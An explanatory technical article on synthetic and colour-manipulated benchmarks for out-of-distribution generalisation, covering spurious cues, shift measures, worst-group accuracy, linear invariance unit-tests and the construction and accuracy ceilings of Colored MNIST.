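# Synthetic and colour-manipulated benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation: design, controls, measurement and reporting

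## What these benchmarks test and which quantities they report

A benchmark for out-of-distribution generalisation measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data that differ from its training data. Many are synthetic. Researchers colour handwritten digits, paste animals onto new backgrounds or simulate signals so that an irrelevant property predicts the right answer during training but not during testing. A model that relies on this property then loses accuracy.

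The standard illustration is a classifier that sorts photographs into cows and camels. Most pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model can do well by using the ground and ignoring the animal. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gave an early example with a commercial image-tagging service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore but no cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added the camels and turned the example into a thought experiment that later papers repeat.

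### Why ordinary training uses the background

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way of training, minimises average error over all training examples. It does not distinguish between features of the animal and features of the background. If 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, the rule "grass means cow" is right 95% of the time on the training pictures and new pictures from the same source. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) calls background colour "a very easy signal to use" and adds that "it barely hurts the loss".

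In their two-bit model, one bit stands for shape and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every dataset. The other stands for colour and agrees 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. The predictor with the lowest average squared error on the training data matches the colour bit whenever the two bits disagree, so it is wrong 90% of the time on test data where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

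In this model shape is an imperfect guide, so colour carries real extra information. But networks use the background even when shape is enough to identify the object, as it is for a cow. One common explanation is simplicity bias, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe as a tendency of networks to prefer features that are easy to fit. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that classifiers can come to use the background without this bias. Their linear classifiers did so on tasks where the intended feature determines the label perfectly, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the background is only partly predictive. The cause is that some combinations of label and background are common and others are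 rare. With this imbalance, a classifier that relies on the background can fit the data with smaller weights, and gradient descent takes a long time to remove a correlation it learned early.

### Terms

The *core feature*, here the animal's shape, is the property that should determine the label. A *spurious cue*, here the ground, is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Cue strength*, $\rho$, is the probability that the cue agrees with the label in a given dataset, where grass agrees with "cow" and sand with "camel". With two equally common classes, the cue predicts the label perfectly at $\rho = 1$, is useless at $\rho = 0.5$, and is wrong every time at $\rho = 0$.

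An *environment*, or domain, is a dataset drawn from one fixed distribution. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, 80% of the cow pictures in one environment show cows on grass, compared with 90% in another. A *group*, or sub-population, contains all examples that have the same label and cue. Two animals and two kinds of ground give four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

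Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in future as it held in the past. But *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of distribution, so requiring complete generality would make them all spurious. The label therefore makes sense only relative to the changes that the benchmark's builder has in mind.

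### Correlation shift and covariate shift

In a *correlation shift*, the relation between cue and label changes. For example, the test set has the same grass and sand, but most of the cows now stand on sand. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not, as when cows and camels are photographed in snow. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes this as a change in $p(x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$ fixed.

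The two definitions overlap. If shape fixes the label without error, a picture of a cow on sand has the same correct label in both environments, so $p(y \mid x)$ over whole images does not move, and the correlation shift is formally a covariate shift too. What moves is $p(y \mid \text{cue})$. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, drew a cleaner line by looking only at features $z$ that do not cause the label. With $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, they defined

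$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz .$$

Here $S$ is the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, and $T$ is the set that occur in both. The first quantity is diversity shift, which measures novelty in the inputs, and the second is correlation shift. Both run from 0 to 1. When grass and sand are equally common in each environment, $D_{\text{cor}}$ reduces to $|\rho_{\text{train}} - \rho_{\text{test}}|$. Lowering cue strength from 0.95 in training to 0.10 at test therefore gives a correlation shift of 0.85 and a diversity shift of 0. Replacing all the test backgrounds with snow gives a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 1.

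Estimates of this kind put Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit benchmark, on the correlation side. They put the camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues on the diversity side, even though the paper introduced them with an example about cows. The classifier's error rose from 19.06% at camera locations in the training set to 41.04% at new ones, which is better evidence about unfamiliar backgrounds than about backgrounds whose correlation with the label is reversed.

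### The common template

Most of the synthetic benchmarks pair a core feature with a cue that strongly predicts the label in training, then weaken or reverse the cue's relationship with the label at test. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of time-series benchmarks, includes a compact example called Spurious-Fourier. Each signal combines a high-frequency peak at 7 or 9 Hz, the core feature, with a low-frequency peak at 2 or 4 Hz, the cue. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The cue agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. ERM scored 9.9% at test, almost exactly the 10% that a model using only the cue would score.

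Benchmarks differ in how they change the cue at test time. Nagarajan and colleagues reversed it completely, to a strength of 0. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses the Spurious-Motif benchmark, in which each graph's label depends on a small motif attached to a larger base. The base is the cue, with a bias of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in training and 1/3 at test, where it carries no information about the label. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) evaluates on three distributions, with the cue aligned, reversed and absent. These choices matter when comparing papers, because the same model can score reasonably well with the cue removed and very poorly with it reversed.

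The builder of a synthetic dataset knows which property sets the label and can check that a model is able to learn it. *WOODS* includes a control task with the 7 and 9 Hz signals alone, without cue or label noise. ERM scores 100% on it, so the 9.9% cannot come from signals that are too hard to tell apart. The builder can also adjust the strength of the cue. Test accuracy fell as Nagarajan and colleagues raised the cue's strength in training from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps. Selecting real photographs gives weaker control over the cue. In *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), a classifier of cows and birds scored 59.9% when background predicted the animal in training, and 80.2% after the researchers balanced the backgrounds.

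These benchmarks give up some realism in exchange for control. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, value synthetic shifts for clean, controlled experiments but doubt that they resemble the shifts of real deployments. Three training methods designed for shifted data clearly outperformed ERM on only one of the paper's ten real-world datasets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Their synthetic shifts were mostly noise, blur and adversarial perturbations, so the result applies to reversed cues only by analogy.

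### The measures

Let $f$ be a trained model, $(x_i, y_i)$ its $n$ training examples, and $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ the training and test distributions. The three basic accuracies are

$$A_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad A_{\text{ID}} = \Pr_{P_{\text{train}}}[f(x)=y], \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = \Pr_{P_{\text{test}}}[f(x)=y].$$

*Training accuracy* counts the examples that the model learned from. *In-distribution (ID) accuracy* uses fresh examples from the same distribution, and *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* uses examples from the shifted one. The *train-test gap* is training accuracy minus OOD accuracy, and it splits into two parts:

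$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{OOD}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{ID}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}})}_{\text{shift}} .$$

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, on which accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. They similarly split the drop into parts due to repeated tuning on the old test set, a change in distribution and sampling error.

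The *per-group error* of group $g$ is $E_g = \Pr[f(x) \neq y \mid g]$, and *worst-group accuracy* is $1 - \max_g E_g$. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy as its main result, with average accuracy beside it, as is now common.

All of these numbers depend on *model selection*, the rule for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the final checkpoint, and on which data that rule may use. *Oracle selection* uses data from the test distribution. Validation data that share the training cue are also a problem, because average accuracy on such data overestimates how well a model generalises, as Delzer and Bender note.

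### A worked example

Suppose a cow-camel classifier labels every training picture correctly. The numbers below are invented results for that classifier on 10,000 new pictures with the same cue strength as the training pictures, 0.95.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| Camels on sand | 4,750 | 4,655 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | 250 | 110 | 44% |
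| Camels on grass | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95% and worst-group accuracy is 32%. The two small groups make up only 5% of the pictures, so their errors barely lower the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found a similar gap in CelebA, a real dataset of celebrity faces. With hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

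If the pictures within each group stay the same and only the proportions change, accuracy at any other cue strength can be calculated from the table. Accuracy is 98% on the two large groups combined and 38% on the two small ones combined, so overall accuracy at cue strength $\rho$ is $0.98\rho + 0.38(1-\rho)$. That gives 68% with the cue balanced, 44% at a strength of 0.1 and 38% with the cue fully reversed. The worst-group figure is useful because no mixture of the four groups can push accuracy below it, which here is 32%. It sets no such limit for images outside those groups, such as a camel in snow.

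With a test strength of 0.1, the train-test gap is $100 - 44 = 56$ points, of which 5 are overfitting and 51 are shift. That split describes the average and can be misleading for rare groups. In the CelebA experiment, ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, including the smallest, 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces. Its accuracy in the worst group fell to 41.1% at test, so it failed to generalise to new examples of the *same group*, which looks a lot like overfitting. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ERM got a similar 37.8% in the worst group at test, but only 40.4% in training. Only per-group training accuracy distinguishes the first model, which memorised its rare examples, from the second, which never fitted them.

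The shift part also has a weakness, because ID and OOD accuracy come from different test sets and one may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs, where densely planted regions are difficult for any model. Where the data allow, they prefer to compare two models on the same test distribution, one of them trained with some examples from that distribution added. In Spurious-Fourier, a model that follows the cue scores 85% in distribution and 10% out of distribution, a gap of 75 points. The core feature agrees with the label only 75% of the time, so a model that relies on it alone can recover at most 65 of those points.

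### Why a gap needs a level

A model that guesses at random between cow and camel has an expected accuracy of 50% on the training pictures, on fresh pictures and on shifted ones, so its train-test gap and both parts of that gap are zero. Its worst-group accuracy is also 50%, compared with 32% for the classifier in the table. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression that uses no features is perfectly stable across environments but has little predictive power. In the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues, always predicting zero gives a squared loss of 0.5 in every environment. On the reversed test data, the shape-based predictor has a lower loss, 0.375, and the ERM predictor has a much higher one, 0.985.

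Ranking models by gap can also mislead someone who cares about accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues compare a hypothetical model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses 5 points and the second 14, but the second is still slightly more accurate after the shift.

A score can be judged against chance at the low end and a *reference model* at the high end. The reference model cannot use the spurious cue, so its score estimates what is achievable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a model that sees only grey images for its coloured-digit experiments. With 500 training examples, the grey model scored 82.0% out of distribution and ERM scored 69.0%. With 2,000 examples, they scored 93.0% and 90.0%. ERM therefore gained 21 points from the extra data, while the grey model, which could not use colour, gained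 11.

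## Simulated vectors with known causes: linear test problems

In the simplest of these benchmarks, each input is a short list of numbers generated from equations the builder wrote. Some are causes of the target and others are effects of it. The builder therefore knows the weight that a correct linear model should put on each number.

Arjovsky and colleagues start from three equations:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

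$X_1$ causes $Y$ and is the core feature. $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and is the spurious cue, because a new environment may produce it differently. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. A regression on both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second.

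The effect gets nearly all the weight because it tracks $Y$ more closely than the cause does. With both inputs, the mean squared error is below 1, and with $X_1$ alone it is 10 or 20. But if someone sets $X_2$ to one million, the regression fitted in the first environment predicts a $Y$ of about 909,000, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ works as well as before.

### Eight variants and two weight errors

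For their experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues gave the causes $Z_1$ and the effects $Z_2$ ten dimensions each and added a ten-dimensional hidden variable $H$:

$$Z_1 = W_{h\to 1}H + N_1, \quad Y = W_{1\to y}Z_1 + W_{h\to y}H + N_y, \quad Z_2 = W_{y\to 2}Y + W_{h\to 2}H + N_2 .$$

The $N$ terms are Gaussian noise, and the model receives $X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$. The three training environments, $e = 0.2$, $2$ and $5$, differ in how noisy the variables are. Three on/off choices give eight variants:

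- $S$ either leaves the inputs alone or scrambles them with an orthogonal matrix, so that every observed number mixes causes and effects.
- The weights on $H$ are either all zero or random. In the second case $H$ is a confounder that the model never sees.
- The noise that changes with the environment is either the noise in $Y$ or the noise in its effects.

The researchers report two errors in the weights and no accuracy. One is the average squared difference between the estimated and true weights on the causes. The other is the size of the weights left on the effects, which should be zero. For scrambled inputs, they first rotate the estimated weights back. These calculations require knowing $W_{1\to y}$ and $S$, which are unknown for real data such as photographs of cows, so they work only with simulated data.

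Reporting the two errors separately distinguishes mistakes that a single accuracy figure would combine. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), an older method that uses statistical tests to look for inputs with stable residuals, rejected most inputs, so its errors were small on the effects and large on the causes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method the paper introduced, had the most accurate weights across the variants, in most cases with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. IRM used the environment $e = 5$ to choose its penalty strength.

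Recovered weights can also explain a failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced REx, which penalises differences in average loss between environments, and ran it on the same simulation. When the noise in the effects varied, REx did about as well as IRM. When the noise in $Y$ varied, in the variant with no scrambling and no confounder, its error on the effects was 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM. The paper works out why for single numbers. With $\hat{Y} = \alpha X_1 + \beta X_2$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the true weights from $X_1$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $X_2$, the expected squared error is

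$$(\alpha + w_1(\beta w_2 - 1))^2\sigma_1^2 + (\beta w_2 - 1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + \beta^2\sigma_2^2 .$$

When $\sigma_Y$ alone changes across environments, the loss is equal in all of them only if $\beta = 1/w_2$. Minimising the remaining loss gives $\alpha = 0$, so REx predicts $Y$ entirely from its effect, the opposite of the intended solution.

The two papers both use the letters O and E for the noise conditions but attach them to opposite cases in their descriptions, so anyone comparing their results should check the labels. In the REx results, every method has zero error on the effects in the scrambled variants, even where the error on the causes was 7.76. In those variants, the methods can be ranked only by their errors on the causes.

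### The linear unit-tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, turned this kind of simulation into a standard set of six problems, three basic ones and a scrambled version of each. They measure prediction error on test data with the spurious features shuffled across examples, which removes the cue's correlation with the target without reversing it. Their reference model, which they call the oracle, is ERM trained on data with the cue already shuffled, and is unrelated to oracle selection. The defaults are five core dimensions, five spurious dimensions and three environments of 10,000 examples each.

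**Example 1** is a regression from causes and effects:

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_e^2), \quad \tilde{y} \sim \mathcal{N}(W_{yx}x_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_e^2), \quad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(W_{xy}\tilde{y}, 1), \quad y = \tfrac{2}{d}\textstyle\sum_j \tilde{y}_j .$$

Here $d = 10$ is the total number of inputs. The problem is meant to catch methods that require too much to stay the same between environments. The distribution of the core features changes, which rules out methods that look for features with a constant distribution. The noise in the target also changes, which rules out ICP. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020), which tests inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA), leaves this problem out because the distribution of $y$ given the core features differs between environments, even though its mean does not.

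A researcher who rebuilt the problem from the text alone would get errors on a different scale from the published ones. With the stated variances $\sigma_e^2$ of 0.1, 1.5 and 2, the lowest error any model could achieve would be 0.02, 0.3 and 0.4, but the oracle's reported errors are 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. The reported errors fit if 0.1, 1.5 and 2 are standard deviations and the target is the plain sum of the $\tilde{y}_j$.

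**Example 2** imitates the cows and camels problem. Apart from noise, the five animal features are all $+0.01$ for a cow and $-0.01$ for a camel, and the five background features are all $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Cue strength is 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 in the three environments, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples. The animal features determine the label perfectly, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so a linear model needs large weights to use them. Gradient descent and most regularisation make such weights hard to reach. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar bias towards small weights.

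**Example 3** gives the core feature a small margin. The label is a fair coin toss, and

$$x_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\pm 0.1,\ 0.1), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\pm\mu_e,\ 0.1),$$

with a new random vector $\mu_e$ for each environment. (The 0.1 for the noise is again printed as a variance but fits the oracle's results only as a standard deviation.) The spurious features separate the two classes widely, but in a different direction each time. The core features separate them in the same direction everywhere, with a slight overlap. To pass, a method has to accept a small training error that it could have avoided.

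The scrambled versions, marked "s", multiply every input by a random rotation that is the same in all environments. They control for methods that succeed only because each observed number is purely core or purely spurious. Aubin and colleagues tested ERM, IRM, IGA and AND-mask, which updates only the parameters whose gradients have the same sign in most environments. The table averages their reported test errors over the three environments. Example 1 is measured by squared error and the others by misclassification rate.

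| Problem | ERM | IRM | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 17.47 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| Example 1s | 13.33 | 11.06 | 17.68 | 11.24 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Example 3s | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

No method passed all six problems. Only IRM and AND-mask came close to the oracle, and only on Example 1. The average errors for that problem understate ERM's failure, because unavoidable noise dominates two of the environments. In the low-noise environment, ERM's error was 1.62 and the oracle's was 0.05.

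In Example 2, IRM's reported errors in the three shuffled environments are 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42, exactly the expected errors of a model that uses only the background. Always predicting the more common animal would give errors of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.30, so every method did worse than a constant prediction in two of the three environments. AND-mask's partial success on Example 3 mostly disappeared after scrambling, probably because it compares gradients one coordinate at a time.

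Some of these failures may be due to model selection. For each method, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data in which the cue still predicted the target. In Example 3, a model that ignores the cue makes a few errors on such data and a model that uses it makes almost none, so this rule favours the model that uses the cue. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo (2022), in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery*, showed that established algorithms could solve one of the problems with better tuning. They also proposed a revised set of tests, on which AND-mask did best.

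### How many environments a method needs

In Example 3, the number of environments determines whether a predictor that uses only the spurious features can look stable. Such a predictor looks stable if its weights $w$ satisfy $w \cdot \mu_e = c$, for the same positive $c$, in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and $w$ has five unknowns, one per spurious dimension, so a solution almost always exists with five or fewer environments and almost never with six or more. With the default three environments, selecting for stability therefore does not favour the core features. Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from two to ten and found that IRM and AND-mask approached the best achievable error on Example 3 at about six. Scrambling did not hurt IRM, but AND-mask still failed on Example 3s, the scrambled version.

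*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports errors with three and six environments. On Example 3, IRM's error fell from 0.48 with three environments to 0.14 with six, and ERM's fell from 0.48 to 0.33, with a spread of 0.18 in both six-environment results. On Example 2, the extra environments did not reduce IRM's error, which went from 0.45 to 0.46.

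The paper adds a penalty on the variance of the model's output. ERM with this penalty scored 0.00 on Example 2 with three environments and 0.02 with six. The animal features are enough for a perfect score in that problem, so the background adds variation to the output without improving accuracy, and the penalty removes that variation. In Example 3 the cue does improve training accuracy, and the penalty made no difference with three environments. Combining the penalty with IRM did worse on Example 2 with more environments, scoring 0.00 with three and 0.43 with six.

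Adding environments can also change the test set. On Example 1, the oracle's error rose from 10.42 to 22.21, with a spread of 39.25, because the test set included the added environments, which had noisier targets. A fixed test set would avoid this.

Theory does not give a single required number of environments either. For IRM with linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the learned representation. For the 20 inputs in their simulation and a representation of rank 10, the guarantee requires more than 12 environments. IRM did well in that simulation with three, and they call their bound pessimistic.

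Recent simulations also differ on how much adding environments helps. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), which still measures weight recovery, compares 2, 3, 5 and 10 environments with 20 variables and finds that the error falls substantially as environments are added. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), the task is to recover the causal graph itself. On graphs with 10 nodes, three environments cut the error by about 75% relative to a random baseline, and adding more brought no further improvement.

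### Recovering the core subspace directly

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, approached the same tests more directly. Their method ISR-Mean averages the examples of one class in each environment. In Example 3, the core part of that average is the same in every environment and the spurious part is $\mu_e$, so the averages differ only along spurious directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which they do not differ, and ERM then trains on those alone. Finding five spurious directions requires averages from six environments. A second method, ISR-Cov, compares the spread of the data between environments and needs only two if the spurious features are noisier in one than in the other.

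On Examples 3 and 3s, the recovery methods matched the oracle once there were more than five environments, while IRM needed more. On Examples 2 and 2s, the recovery methods needed only a few environments to match the oracle. Example 3 could not test ISR-Cov properly because its noise is the same in every environment, so Wang and colleagues built a variant whose noise differs between environments. ISR-Cov matched the oracle on this variant with two or more environments. Both algorithms must be given the number of core dimensions, which is known only in simulations.

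The threshold of six environments depends partly on how the benchmark is built. In Example 3 the two classes have opposite means, $+\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so the second class adds no new direction. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that without this symmetry, $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments are enough for $k$ classes and $d_s$ spurious dimensions. For two classes and five spurious dimensions, that is four environments.

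### From linear tests to neural networks

Linear tests are easy, with plenty of data and a core feature that a linear model can use. Failing one counts against a claim that the method finds stable features in general, since a neural network adds further difficulties. But the failure may also come from the tuning rule, from too few environments, or from a problem that violates one of the method's assumptions, as changing noise in the target does for REx. Researchers can check each of these explanations in a simulation, with little compute, before training a network.

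Passing a linear test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a network must learn its features as well as how to weight them. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analysed a simple Gaussian model in which linear IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more environments than spurious dimensions. This guarantee does not hold for non-linear predictors, and IRM can fail on the same model. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, so a result for unlimited data may not hold for a finite training set.

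Subspace recovery can transfer unevenly from linear test problems to image data. Wang, Si and colleagues could not apply it to raw images, so they applied it to the features of trained networks and replaced only the last layer. On CelebA, with an ERM-trained network, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.4% to 55.4% with ISR-Mean and to 79.7% with ISR-Cov, though ISR-Cov also lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. ISR-Cov's larger gain fits the theory, since the data have only two environments and ISR-Cov needs no more. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, they used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. There were again two environments, but ISR-Mean did better, raising worst-group accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov reached only 55.8%.

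## Colored MNIST: construction, ceilings and first results

MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the digits red or green to test IRM on a problem where a network has to learn its features from pixels. Unlike a linear model, such a network has no single weight that shows how much it relies on colour. But the benchmark's designer sets every probability, so we can calculate in advance what a model should score if it uses only shape or only colour.

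### The recipe

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which serves for both training and scoring.
3. Copy the final label to make a colour code, and flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

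Cue strength is therefore 0.8 and 0.9 in the two training environments and 0.1 at test. Red usually goes with label 1 in training but with label 0 at test.

The colour has to come from the final label. If it came from the preliminary label with the same error rates, it would agree with the final label on only 67.5% of the training images and add nothing to what the shape already reveals, so ERM would gain nothing by using it. Descriptions of the dataset can obscure this distinction. For example, *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a rival to IRM, swaps the two colours, which is harmless, but also describes one training environment as giving green digits a 90% chance of being in 5-9. Taken literally, this describes a different dataset, because in that environment of the original, the colour correctly indicates whether the digit is in 0-4 or 5-9 only 70% of the time.

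The network receives a 14 × 14 image with a red and a green channel (392 numbers), and each training environment has 25,000 images. *GRIT* (2025) uses the same construction but divides the data more strictly. It splits MNIST's official training digits into two sets of 25,000 and a validation set of 10,000 before any colouring, so that no digit appears in two sets in different colours. It reserves the 10,000 official test digits for the final evaluation.

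### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

The table gives the expected make-up of 10,000 images from the two training environments combined, and of 10,000 test images. A feature is "right" when it indicates the final label.

| Shape | Colour | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

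A model that uses only shape gets 7,500 images right (75%) in both training and test, while one that uses only colour gets 8,500 right (85%) in training and 1,000 (10%) at test.

In the training environments, combining digit shape with colour is no more accurate than using colour alone. The two features predict different labels for 3,250 of the training images, and colour is right on 65% of those, so the most accurate rule is always to follow colour. Nothing else in the image predicts which labels the builder flipped, so no classifier can average more than 85% accuracy on fresh images from these environments.

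ERM relies on colour because of the label noise. Without that noise, shape would determine the label perfectly, and minimising training error would favour learning shape. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that ERM is especially useful in "realizable" problems, where some available model makes no errors. Colour becomes the better predictor across the combined training data once the builder flips more than 15% of the labels, and in each environment separately above 20%. At 25%, ERM minimises training error by using colour, which makes it fail at test.

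More data cannot fix this in Colored MNIST, because colour would still predict the training labels better than digit shape does. Extra examples did bring ERM close to the grey-image model in the coloured-digit experiments described earlier, but few of the labels there can have been wrong.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varied label noise directly in text data. As the researchers flipped a larger share of labels without changing the shortcut, ERM came to rely on the shortcut and its test performance collapsed, while IRM was largely unaffected. This supports treating label noise as an adjustable benchmark setting and reporting it alongside cue strength.

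The label noise compresses the accuracy scale. If a colour-blind model puts a digit in the wrong half, it still has a 25% chance of matching the final label, so each percentage point of digit errors lowers accuracy by only half a point. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) avoids this by scoring its models against the preliminary labels as well as the noisy ones. Against the preliminary labels, a perfect shape model scores 100%, and a colour-only model scores 67.5% in training and 30% at test.

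The 75% ceiling applies to models that ignore colour, but a model that read the colours backwards would get 90% on the test set. A test accuracy clearly above 75% is a warning sign. Nothing in the training data indicates that the colours will reverse, so that information must have come from somewhere else, such as tuning on test data.

Papers that report distance from a ceiling need to define that ceiling. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a variant based on odd and even digits and reports how far each method falls below the Bayes-optimal accuracy, the highest accuracy possible for any classifier in that test environment. On the 2019 test set, the Bayes-optimal accuracy would be 90%, and a perfect shape model would fall 15 points below it.

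### What ERM scored

The first three rows of the table are means over ten runs by Arjovsky and colleagues. The rest follow from the recipe.

| Model | Training | Test | Gap | Test score below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 | 70.3 | 57.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Colour only | 85 | 10 | 75 | 65 |
| Shape only, no digit errors | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
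| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The grey-image network is the reference model, and its 73.0% accuracy shows how close this kind of network can get to the 75% ceiling in practice. By the half-point rule, the network puts about 96% of the test digits in the correct half.

ERM's 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the accuracy of a fixed colour rule on 50,000 images varies by only about 0.2 points between random draws. The score must therefore have been measured on training images, and the excess must come from memorising noise, in the form of individual exceptions to the colour rule.

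Judging by its test score, the network seems to have memorised more than the 2.4 points by which its training accuracy exceeds the ceiling. If, on fresh images, it follows shape in a fraction $q$ of the conflicts between shape and colour, and colour in the rest, it scores $10 + 65q$ at test and $85 - 10q$ on fresh images from the training environments. Its test score of 17.1 then gives $q \approx 0.11$, which corresponds to 83.9 on the fresh training-environment images. Any other departure from the colour rule would lose more accuracy on those images for each point gained at test, so 83.9% is the most the network could average on them. Overfitting therefore accounts for at least 3.5 points of the 70.3-point gap between training and test accuracy, and the shift for at most 66.8.

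Other experiments show that ERM does not always exceed the ceiling. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the dataset and got 84.9% in training and 10.5% at test, close to the colour-only rule's scores. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used only the digits 0 and 1 and a single training environment with a cue strength of 0.9. Their ERM model scored 90% on held-out images from the training distribution and 10% at test, exactly what colour alone would give. The extra points in the original result come from how that network was trained, and the colour ceiling better predicts accuracy on fresh data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) separates these extra points from the accuracy due to colour by testing on fresh images with colour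 errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

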